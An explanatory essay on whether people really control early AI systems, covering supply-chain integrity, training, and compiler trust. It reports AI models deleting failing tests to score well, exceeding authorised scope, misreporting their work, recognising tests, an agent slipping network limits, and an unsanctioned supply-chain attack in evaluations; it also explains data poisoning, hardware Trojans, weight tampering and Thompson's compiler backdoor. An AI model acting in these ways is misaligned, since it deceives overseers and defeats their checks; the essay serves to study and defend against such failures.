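# Whether trusted hardware and supply chains give people control over early AI systems

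## The claim that people control early AI systems, and what lies beneath it

Nearly all the AI systems that people now talk to or use for software work are neural networks, which are very large calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the programs that adjust the numbers, companies gather the text and other data, and a few manufacturers supply the chips. These systems have also begun to help engineer later ones, and many of the companies that build them want them to do much more of that work. Wherever such a series of systems leads, people seem at least to decide where it starts, because they build the first one.

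That belief is a claim about *initial control*, people's ability to determine the goals and behaviour an AI system starts with. It depends on five premises, which are reconstructed here because people who hold the view tend to leave most of them unstated. Some of those people would word the premises differently.

1. People make the starting state of an early AI system. They supply its code, its data and the machines it runs on.
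2. That starting state fixes the system's goals and behaviour.
3. The tools, chips and data carry out what people specified, with nothing added or changed.
4. People can check that they do.
5. The hold survives once AI systems write code and help to build their successors.

Hardly anyone disputes that people make the starting state, at least for now. The other four premises are disputed, and they can fail separately. For example, a chip might carry out its instructions perfectly while those instructions produce a model that nobody wanted. The premise about checking is slightly different from the rest, because people could have control without being able to confirm it. But a laboratory that cannot check doesn't know whether it has control, which is a poor basis for letting one AI system build the next.

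Fenwick, an invented laboratory that will serve as an example, has sixty people who are training one model, Wren, to write software. It rents accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of training and running neural networks) in another company's data centre. It downloads most of its software for free, collects public code and text from the web, and pays contractors to write examples of good answers. The staff have written on a single page that they want Wren to write code that works, tell users the truth about that code, and stop when someone tells it to. If all goes well, Wren will later help to build Wren 2.

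### What training does

Before training, Wren is a file of several billion random numbers called weights. Training changes these numbers, and their final values determine how the network behaves.

A stretch of text goes in, also as numbers. The computer multiplies and adds its way through the weights, and out comes a probability for every fragment of text that could follow. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.001. The training program turns this into a single number, the loss, which is commonly minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the fragment that really came next. Here that is about 6.9; a perfect prediction would score 0. The program then works out, for each weight separately, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and moves it in whichever direction lowers the loss:

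$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is one weight, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is a small step size the engineers choose. One step barely changes the network, but over trillions of fragments it learns to assign high probability to plausible continuations. Doing that well for computer code requires something close to knowing how code works.

The result is a model that continues text, which is not yet what Fenwick's page describes. So Fenwick continues with much the same procedure on narrower material, first using the contractors' sample answers and then exercises in which a person or a program scores Wren's attempts and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Nobody ever writes an instruction into the model telling it to be truthful to users. The page of aims affects Wren only through the examples and scores that people chose with it in mind.

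Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, distinguish "symbolic" from "trained" objects. A training script is symbolic, so someone can read it and work out what it will do. A file of weights is trained, and reading the numbers is not enough to work out how the model will behave. Comparing two versions of a script shows which lines changed, while comparing two versions of Wren shows several billion slightly different numbers. Running the same training twice usually produces different files, so repeating the run is not a simple way to check the weights. This makes tampering with training data convenient for an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas the effect of a tampered set of examples blends into the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace.

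### The layers, from chip to weights

Fenwick's staff wrote only a small part of what produces Wren. The rest comes from its supply chain, which includes every party and step that chips, software, data and models pass through before use.

Chip design is the bottom layer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts five large designers of AI accelerators, which together account for most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of what those five shipped between April and June 2026, Google for 25.4%, Amazon for 4.6%, AMD for 4.1% and Huawei for 3.2%, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Most of the underlying estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two, so the order of the three small shares means little, but this uncertainty is less likely to explain the gap between the top two and the rest. Other companies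 also help with design, as Broadcom and MediaTek do for Google's chips. Someone with access to the design files at any of these firms could add unauthorised circuitry, known as a hardware Trojan. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a hardware Trojan could corrupt a model, plant hidden behaviour in it or leak information from it.

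Most chip designers do not own a factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) cites figures from the market analysts TrendForce that put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at 72.5%, Samsung's at 5.9% and that of China's SMIC at 5.4%. These figures include phone chips and many other products, so TSMC's share probably understates how much leading AI accelerators depend on it. TSMC's most advanced production lines were also running at full capacity, so a designer who came to distrust one plant would have few alternatives. A fabrication plant receives a design as patterns to print, and staff there could alter the patterns or the materials in ways the designer never sees.

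The supply chain is even more concentrated further up. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. ASML does not choose what its machines print, so its power is mostly over who gets to make advanced chips. Slipping a change into a particular chip would be much harder for ASML than for the chipmaker.

During training, an accelerator keeps the weights and data in stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside the processor in the same package. Three companies supply nearly all of this memory. In Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK Hynix had 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounding takes the sum past 100). Each stack sits on a small logic chip that manages the traffic, and a malicious change to that chip could in principle send the processor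 a different number from the one stored. Somebody could also swap or add a component at the plants that package the memory and processor together, many of which belong to TSMC.

Firms such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then build the packages into servers. Every server contains firmware, the software stored inside a device that starts before anything else does. The network card, the power controller and the small management computer that lets an operator restart the machine remotely all have firmware. Anyone who can alter it can run code beneath everything Fenwick installs. Large training runs use many of these parts. AMD's Helios system links 72 accelerators and Google's Ironwood chips come in pods of 9,216, so the data in a run also passes through a lot of networking equipment. Because Fenwick rents the hardware, the data-centre operator's staff can reach this firmware, while Fenwick's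 own engineers mostly cannot.

The toolchain is the layer above the machines, made up of the compilers, libraries and build programs that turn written code into what a machine runs. Nvidia supplies a large part of it for its own chips under the name CUDA, so one company supplies both the chips and much of the toolchain for them. Most of the rest is open-source software from thousands of volunteers and firms. To try to measure how much there is, Cesarano and Monperrus took 48 widely used projects, covering everything from data collection to serving a finished model. These depend directly on 4,664 other packages. Following those dependencies to the end gives 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. One training run would not load all of that, but a laboratory of sixty people could not read even a small part of it.

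A tampered compiler or library could alter the arithmetic of training, or do anything else that the user's account permits. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 someone uploaded a package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, the library many laboratories use to train their models. People who installed PyTorch's test builds got this package instead of the real component, and it collected user names and private files and sent them out. It did not interfere with training, but code in that position could have.

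Fenwick's engineers write the training code themselves, on top of those libraries. This code sets the loss, the step size, the order of the data and the rule for scoring Wren's attempts. People usually mean this layer when they say that humans program AI. It is the easiest layer to inspect because it is short and written for people to read, but an insider could still change a scoring rule by editing one line.

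The data has the widest set of suppliers, because anyone who can publish a web page or a code repository could be one. Commercial vendors, Fenwick's contractors and, later, users who click "thumbs up" on an answer supply the rest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) treats outside data and hardware components alike, since both can carry attacks from upstream. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. An outsider can try to poison Fenwick's web collection without any access to Fenwick, but can only hope that the planted text survives its filters. Poisoning the contractors' sample answers usually takes an insider, who could look at the filters first. The software that fetches and sorts the data also has settings, such as where to route each source and how often to retry a failed download. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that editing one of these can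 change the make-up of a training set without changing the sources or the training code.

Finally, anyone who can write to the disks that store the weights could edit them. Fenwick saves a copy of Wren every few hours during training, on disks that belong to the data-centre operator. Crude edits are detectable because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, adding random noise to weights makes the loss jump, and developers have a log of what the loss should be. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone who trains a separate, doctored model and replaces the real file with it. Even without an intruder, the weights change again before customers get them, because developers commonly round the numbers to lower precision so that the model costs less to run. Researchers have built models in which this rounding triggers bad behaviour.

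### Integrity, trust and what a guarantee rests on

The main risk at these layers is a loss of integrity, which means freedom from unauthorised change. Security engineers distinguish this from confidentiality, which means secrecy. Stealing Wren's weights would breach confidentiality. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how a thief could gain years of costly work at once, remove the safeguards and pass the model on. Fenwick's own copy would be unchanged. If someone replaced Wren's weights with others, however, the intruder would decide what Fenwick's customers run, even if no secret leaked. Initial control depends mostly on integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne consider more neglected than confidentiality, with no equivalent of the detailed security levels that the research institute RAND has drawn up against the theft of weights.

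Integrity has limits even when a laboratory achieves it. A change is unauthorised only relative to someone's authority, so integrity gives little protection against the person who holds that authority. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls and claim a business need for unusual access. Perhaps for this reason, their definition of integrity covers secret changes as well as unauthorised ones. The claim that people control the system could therefore be true even if only one person controls it. A model with perfect integrity may also behave badly if it learned something nobody wanted from training and data that nobody had tampered with.

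The word "trusted" also misleads newcomers. In security engineering, a part is trusted if the system relies on it, so that its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has examined it. It is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. None of Fenwick's staff has ever seen the firmware in its rented servers, but Fenwick trusts it in this sense because nobody can train Wren on those servers without running the firmware.

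The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is all the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, so its size depends on the guarantee. If Fenwick wants to know that nobody has altered a file of weights since the staff saved it, it can record a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and compare later. It then relies on the hash calculation, the machine that does it (a cheap one from another maker will do) and whoever guards the record. If Fenwick wants to know that the weights are what its own code and data produce, the trusted computing base includes the accelerators, the memory, the firmware, the compiler, every library that ran, and the software that fetched the data. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a matching hash can't show this, because an intact file could still have come from some other procedure. The premise that tools, chips and data carry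 out what people specified requires everything on this list to be trustworthy, and the premise about checking requires that somebody be able to find out whether it is.

### Three things that "control" can mean

Fenwick chooses Wren's inputs: the data, the loss, the scoring rule and the chips. This is one kind of control, and people who say that an AI system only does what its makers programmed often mean no more than this. A stronger kind is getting Wren to behave as described on Fenwick's page. A third is being able to stop the system by halting the training run, cutting off users or switching off the servers.

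Someone can have some of these kinds of control without the others. If the program that scores Wren's exercises counts failed software tests, and Wren learns to delete the tests, then Fenwick chose every input but did not get the behaviour it wanted, though it can still stop the run. A small firm that downloads a finished copy of Wren chose none of the inputs, but it may be happy with the behaviour and can switch off its own copy. If a thief takes the weights of a well-behaved Wren, Fenwick got the behaviour it wanted but cannot stop the stolen copy. Stopping a system also depends on the layers beneath it, since a command to halt a job in a rented data centre passes through the operator's software and the servers' firmware.

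Initial control, as defined at the start, is about goals and behaviour. That people make an early system's starting state shows only that they choose the inputs, and the ability to stop Wren is Fenwick's fallback if the behaviour is wrong. To infer intended behaviour from chosen inputs, we must assume that the starting state fixes the system's goals, and that it fixes them as people intended. That assumption would still need an argument even if every chip and compiler in the supply chain were trustworthy.

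## Whether writing the code sets the goals

Suppose that nobody has tampered with anything, so Fenwick's chips compute correctly, its libraries match their documentation, and the data is what the staff think it is. It may seem obvious that Fenwick then chooses Wren's goals. People were arguing about a version of this claim before anyone had built an electronic computer.

### An old dispute about programmed machines

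In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To counter exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was describing only that engine, and she did not claim that the people giving the orders would foresee everything that followed from them. People have since used her remark more broadly, as a guarantee that a machine does only what its makers tell it.

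The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought that Lovelace had judged fairly on the evidence she had. But he pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated later machines, including ones that learn. He answered the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry. He thought the objection came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to predict its reply to an untried number by studying its earlier replies.

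Surprise alone is weak evidence against control, though. Turing wrote every line of that program, and presumably it did what he wanted. His proposal for building an intelligent machine is a harder case. He estimated that writing out an adult mind by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years, so he suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped this program could be short, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

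Fenwick builds Wren in roughly this way, with a fairly short training program and several billion random numbers as the blank sheets. Turing expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He therefore found it strange to insist, as Lovelace had, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He also explained how a machine that follows fixed rules can change its rules. The rules for learning stay fixed, and the ones that change are more modest and temporary. In Wren, the fixed rules are the training code, and the changeable ones are somewhere in the weights. Lovelace's remark therefore describes the training code well but the weights rather badly.

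In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that people can always step in and change what a machine does because they made it. He described checkers programs that adjusted their strategy by studying past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of this. The programmers had still chosen the goal, which was to win. Wiener worried more about cases where people choose the wrong goal. If a bottle factory's program maximises output, the owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points even if that means losing the country, if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener wrote that when we cannot interfere with a machine in time, we had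 better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) seems at first to take the other side. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, was answering people who thought that an AI able to edit its own code would delete its makers' constraints. He argued that any decision to delete them would have to come from the program, because the program is the AI, and there is no ghost inside the machine that reads the code and decides whether to follow it. He retold a tutor's story about students who politely explained what they wanted in the comments of their programs, which the computer ignores. Even Deep Blue, which played chess far better than its programmers, got every good move through a chain of causes that began with their code.

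I'd-rather-not-choose readings aside, the three positions are compatible.

Yudkowsky was writing about what causes a machine's behaviour, Turing about whether its makers can foresee it, and Wiener about whether they would want it. A laboratory could be right that everything Wren does began with Fenwick's choices, yet neither foresee nor want the result. Yudkowsky also allowed for "any causal dependencies on sensory data" that the programmers had built in, and nearly everything in a trained model depends on data.

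### One program, two datasets

The simplest game-playing programs that Wiener described had a hand-written objective. The programmer gave numerical weights to factors such as each piece gained or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and the program picked the move with the highest total. Anyone can read the formula to learn the program's objective, or change a number in it to make the program play more boldly.

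A training program also contains an objective, but it is usually no more than an instruction to match the examples. Here is a complete one, for a model with a single weight:

```python
from math import exp

w = 0.0
for x, y in data * 50:
    p = 1 / (1 + exp(-w * x))
    w = w - (p - y) * x
```

The model controls a machine that receives two messages, "stop" (`x` is 1) and "carry on" (`x` is −1). The model outputs `p`, the probability that the machine halts. In each example, `y` is 1 if the machine should halt and 0 if it should keep going. The last line is the update rule from the previous section with a step size of 1.

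Suppose the first dataset has two examples, which are to halt on "stop" and to keep going on "carry on". The weight starts at 0, so the model gives halting a probability of 0.5 whatever the message. The first example moves the weight to 0.5, and after 100 updates the weight is about 4.6. The machine then halts with probability 0.99 on "stop" and 0.01 on "carry on". The second dataset has the same two messages with the answers swapped. The first update moves the weight to −0.5 and the weight ends at about −4.6, so the machine almost always keeps going on "stop" and halts on "carry on".

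A reviewer could study those lines closely and still not know which machine they will produce. Adding a comment such as "this machine must always obey a stop command" would make no difference, just as it made none for the students in Yudkowsky's story.

The example makes control look easier than it is, because the machine only ever meets two situations and both are in the data. Wren will meet a great many situations that are not in its data. Suppose that in every example Fenwick collected, the command to stop arrived at six o'clock, the end of the working day. A model that halts on command would fit those examples perfectly, and so would one that halts at six o'clock. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he expected that a very large number of solutions would do so. He gave this as a reason why a random search might work well. For a laboratory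 it is a problem, because a satisfied teacher doesn't know which of the solutions the search has found.

### What shapes a modern model

Most of what Wren can do comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The text includes honest advice, fraud, and both careful and careless code. A model that predicts all of it well has to be able to produce all of it. Fenwick can filter the text, but nobody there will read more than a tiny part of it.

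Developers then try to narrow this range. Several of them write a specification, a document describing how the model should behave, including when instructions conflict. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Fenwick's single page is a small version of such a document. Developers can train a model on a specification by having people write sample answers that follow it, having another AI model grade answers against it, or including the document itself in the training text. With any of these methods, what the model learns may differ from what the document's writers meant.

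Feedback is another influence. A person, or an AI model standing in for one, sees two answers and picks the better. From many such choices the developer trains a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. A common method assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. The scores record what the judges preferred. If tired judges tend to prefer confident answers, confidence earns a higher score whether or not the answers are right.

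Training on scored exercises like Wren's is usually called reinforcement learning. The score may come from a reward model or from a program that, for instance, runs software tests. Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. By that reckoning, 100,000 pass-or-fail exercises give Wren at most 100,000 bits, roughly enough to store 2,000 words of plain text. That is not much information to determine the behaviour of several billion weights. Turing proposed using rewards to teach the machine to obey orders in a language, then giving most of the teaching as orders. Developers do something similar when they combine scores with sample answers and written instructions, though the instructions help only as far as the machine has learned to obey them.

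### How a correct score can teach the wrong thing

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not want. An example would be Wren deleting the failed tests instead of fixing the code. A small calculation shows how this can happen even when the code and the machines have no faults.

Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that grows as the model moves away from its earlier behaviour. If training under such a penalty reached its optimum, the probability of each response $y$ would be

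$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability before this stage, $r$ is the score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of every response that scores 1 grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, relative to every response that scores 0.

Now give Wren a hard exercise with three possible responses. The starting percentages are invented.

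| Wren's response | Score | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixes the code | 1 | 0.1% | 6% |
| Admits that it could not | 0 | 98.9% | 38% |
| Deletes the failed tests | 1 | 1% | 57% |

The scoring program ran exactly as Fenwick wrote it. It rewarded any run with no failed tests, so training made real fixes and test deletions more likely by the same factor. On an easy exercise, where Wren already fixes the code 30% of the time and deletes tests 1% of the time, the same training would raise those rates to about 95% and 3%. So Fenwick might see excellent results on most exercises while Wren learned to cheat on the hard ones.

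If Fenwick noticed the deletions, it could also correct this by scoring them −1. The deletions would then almost disappear, and Wren would fix the code 13% of the time and admit failure the other 87%. Scoring this way gives Fenwick real control, but only over the kinds of cheating that the scoring program can recognise. The formula also leaves out that real training generalises from one exercise to others.

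### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on sample answers about one subject can change how it behaves on others. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that their developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on one narrow kind of material, assistant answers containing code with security flaws. According to a follow-up paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also behaved in toxic and otherwise troubling ways on general prompts. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

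The comparison runs make this result hard to dismiss. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training on code is not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational did not produce it either, so the flaws alone can't explain it, and the context in which the assistant supplied them must matter. One natural reading is that a model that learns to supply flawed code without a good reason also learns something about what sort of assistant it is. Another, suggested by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow training erodes the good behaviour that earlier training instilled. The two explanations may overlap.

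Whichever explanation is right, the experimenters chose every example in the extra training, and an engineer who wanted only a model that writes insecure code would have got more than that. Fenwick could end up with similar training data by accident if a hurried contractor wrote a few thousand sample answers with careless security and Fenwick approved them because the code runs. It is unclear whether this would be enough to change Wren's general conduct, since the published result depends on the model and the framing. But Fenwick could not rule that out by checking that the file of answers is the one the contractor sent.

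### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the company had found in internal tests that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without asking for further instructions. It also showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to users.

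Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to external tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within permitted limits. This fits the pattern in the calculation above, where training a model not to give up also favours whatever else gets a task finished. It doesn't establish the cause, because OpenAI had not yet investigated why the model had got worse.

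None of these accounts mentions tampering. It could have gone unreported, but it isn't needed to explain what happened. OpenAI chose the training code, the data and the scores, and had a clear idea of the behaviour it wanted, but the model behaved differently. A perfect record of every input would have helped its staff look for the cause, but would not have made the model behave as they intended.

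An incident with another OpenAI model that month is a reminder of Wiener's worry about timing. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent meant to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had enough control to stop the run, but only after the unwanted behaviour had taken place.

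### How far developers do shape behaviour

Despite these problems, models mostly do what their developers trained them to do, which is why people can use them for work every day. OpenAI also caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in testing, before its public release. The comparison runs for emergent misalignment are encouraging too, because choosing different training examples avoided the harm.

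Some recent measurements show developers moving their models' behaviour in the direction they want. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release in September, through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from the same generation as the shelved one. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what it could not do.

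On OpenAI's internal set of prompts designed to induce errors, Terra's error rate at low reasoning effort was 16.7%, compared with 53.6% for the older Terra. At maximum effort, the newer Terra's error rate was 4.3%. The same model therefore made about four times as many errors at low effort as at maximum effort, so even a complete account of its weights would leave out a setting that affects its behaviour.

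These are a developer's tests of its own products. They cover particular kinds of conduct, such as keeping within scope or reporting honestly, so a good result does not measure how well a product follows a whole published specification. Measuring that would require turning each clause into test cases and deciding what counts as compliance, which is hard for a clause like "tell users the truth about the code" and harder where two clauses conflict.

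The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity scenarios before the model's release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, here meaning an attack through software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 did so in none of a smaller set. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued after an explicit statement that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it acknowledged in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope, but went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

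AISI ran these simulated tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Still, Astra did about twice as well as Sol in OpenAI's simulation of coding work and more than four times as badly in AISI's scenarios. These results are compatible, because OpenAI may well have improved the model's conduct in ordinary work while it got worse in situations that look more like a contest. The reasoning that AISI recorded also suggests that the model sometimes broke rules it understood, so teaching a model what a specification requires doesn't ensure that it will comply.

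OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer thezvi quotes the company's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.1 Astra had also failed on honest reporting, among other points, so OpenAI seems to have found this hard to train even when it was looking for it. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore mean that developers are losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading. That goes a little beyond the evidence, but developers do learn less from a test if the model can distinguish it from real use.

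### What custody of the inputs is worth

The premise that the starting state fixes an AI system's goals and behaviour is fairly accurate about what causes them. Wren's goals can only come from its code, its data, the machines that ran the training and whatever it encounters in use. "Fixes" is a little strong, because repeating a training run usually gives different weights. The premise is false if it means that people get the goals they intended, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample.

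Custody of the inputs, meaning the power to decide what goes into training and keep others from changing it, still matters a great deal. In the one-weight example, someone who swapped two answers would reverse the machine's behaviour without touching the program. If an outsider can do that to Wren, the outsider has at least as much say as Fenwick in how Wren starts out, and Fenwick's careful page of aims would not prevent the tampering.

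A firm can make up for some lost custody by choosing among finished models, though probably not for most of it. It might train nothing itself, test a dozen models from other people and keep the one that behaves best. OpenAI exercised a similar power when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the firm can choose only from behaviour that somebody else has already produced, and only as far as its tests can tell the models apart. A deliberate backdoor is meant to defeat those tests by staying hidden until its author's chosen conditions appear.

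To control Wren initially, Fenwick must therefore keep others from altering the training inputs and understand what Wren will learn from them. Better security helps with the second task mainly by making experiments trustworthy. If Fenwick changes a scoring rule and Wren's behaviour changes, the staff can attribute the change to the rule only if nothing else in the training setup changed.

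## Whether the software tools can be trusted

Fenwick's engineers can read their own training code, and with enough patience they could read some of the libraries beneath it. But what they read is source code, which a processor can't run directly. A compiler first translates it into a binary, a file of instructions that the processor can run. (Python code is run by another program, which is itself a binary.) The compiler is also a program, so it too exists as both source code and a binary. A 1984 lecture showed that the two can differ without anyone noticing.

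### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie, gave the lecture when he received the Turing Award. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built up his argument in three stages, and the first looks like a game. The task is to write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source. Thompson's example was in the language C, but in Python two lines are enough:

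```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` is a template for the whole program, with a gap where the string itself belongs. The last line fills the gap with the string and prints the result, which is the same two lines. Thompson pointed out that such a program can easily be written by another program and can carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

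The C compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the source of the next. C programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line, which the computer stores as a number. The compiler's source defined `\n` simply as `\n`, which worked because the existing binary already contained the number. To add a new symbol, such as `\v` for a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write the tab's number, 11, into the source. Once that version is compiled and installed, the programmer can replace the 11 with `\v`. Later versions will still translate `\v` correctly because each binary passes the 11 on to the next, even though it no longer appears in the source.

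Thompson's last stage used the same gap to hide something harmful. He changed the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added code that accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change, which needed the copying trick from the first stage. Whenever the compiler translated its own source, this change inserted both changes into the new binary. After compiling the altered source once, he could delete both changes from it. The clean source would then keep producing a tampered compiler, which would keep adding the password code to the login program, "with no trace in source anywhere".

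Thompson had read of the possibility in Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 Air Force review of Multics, an earlier operating system. The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson tried the attack on an experimental victim, who never noticed it. Even translating the binaries back into readable instructions didn't reveal the attack, because the compiler had also tampered with the translation program.

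Suppose one of Fenwick's engineers reads every line of source code for the compiler and the login program, finds nothing wrong, and recompiles both. Her reading rules out anything harmful in the source and tells her what the programs would do if compiled faithfully. But she still doesn't know what her binaries do, because she compiled them with the tampered compiler. The hidden change remains in the machine code, where someone with untampered tools and a great deal of time could find it.

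Thompson himself drew a stronger conclusion: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." By that standard, a laboratory that depends on thousands of other people's packages could not trust its software. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* argues instead that everyone has to trust other people, and that the real problem was the lack of any practical way to check independently that a binary matches its source.

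### Checking a compiler with another compiler

One such check is to build the program again. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current date into its output. Volunteers in the Reproducible Builds project have spent more than a decade removing such differences, and the Linux distribution Debian can now reproduce the great majority of its packages. If someone swaps a finished binary for a malicious one, anyone who rebuilds the program from source can see that the files differ.

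Wheeler points out in a note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture that this does not catch Thompson's attack. If everyone rebuilds with the same tampered compiler, everyone gets the same tampered file. Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which developed an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on four compilers.

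The simplest case is a compiler whose makers say they built it from its own source. The tester needs the suspect binary (A), its published source (S), and a second compiler (T) that other people wrote.

| Step | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compiles S with T | A new compiler, X |
| 2 | Compiles S again, this time with X | Another compiler, Y |
| 3 | Compares Y with A, bit for bit | Match or mismatch |

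The binaries of X and A will almost certainly differ, because T translates code in its own way. But if A has not been tampered with, both are translations of S, so they should behave alike. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers translate a program that prints 2 + 2. The binaries differ, but both print 4. X and A are themselves compilers, so they should produce identical output when each translates S. X produces Y from S, and A's makers supposedly produced A from S in the same way, so Y should match A exactly. But if A contains Thompson's change, it has code that is not in S. T should not add that code to X, so Y will lack it and will not match A.

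The method only works if the compiler that S describes always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler found that many makers had not kept enough information to rebuild their own binaries, so he recommends first compiling S the way the makers say they did and checking that the result is A. This test is meant to show that the tester has the right source, settings and libraries, but a tampered compiler can still pass it.

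T must compile S correctly and must not contain the same hidden change. It can be slow, or even contain malicious code that doesn't affect this test. The test is hard for an attacker to defeat, because the tester can choose T after the attack has taken place, or write one specially. The computer that runs the test must also run the programs correctly. Thompson warned that a change hidden in microcode, the instructions inside a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". A tester can reduce this risk by running the steps on different makes of machine.

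When the test succeeds, people can rely on what they find in the compiler's source, but they still have to read it. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to the programs it compiled that reported on the programs' use. His method would not normally catch this. A mismatch also doesn't prove an attack, since an ordinary bug in either compiler can cause one. Still, Wheeler got the method to work on GCC, a large compiler that builds much of the world's free software, and he tested it on a small Lisp compiler that did contain a malicious change.

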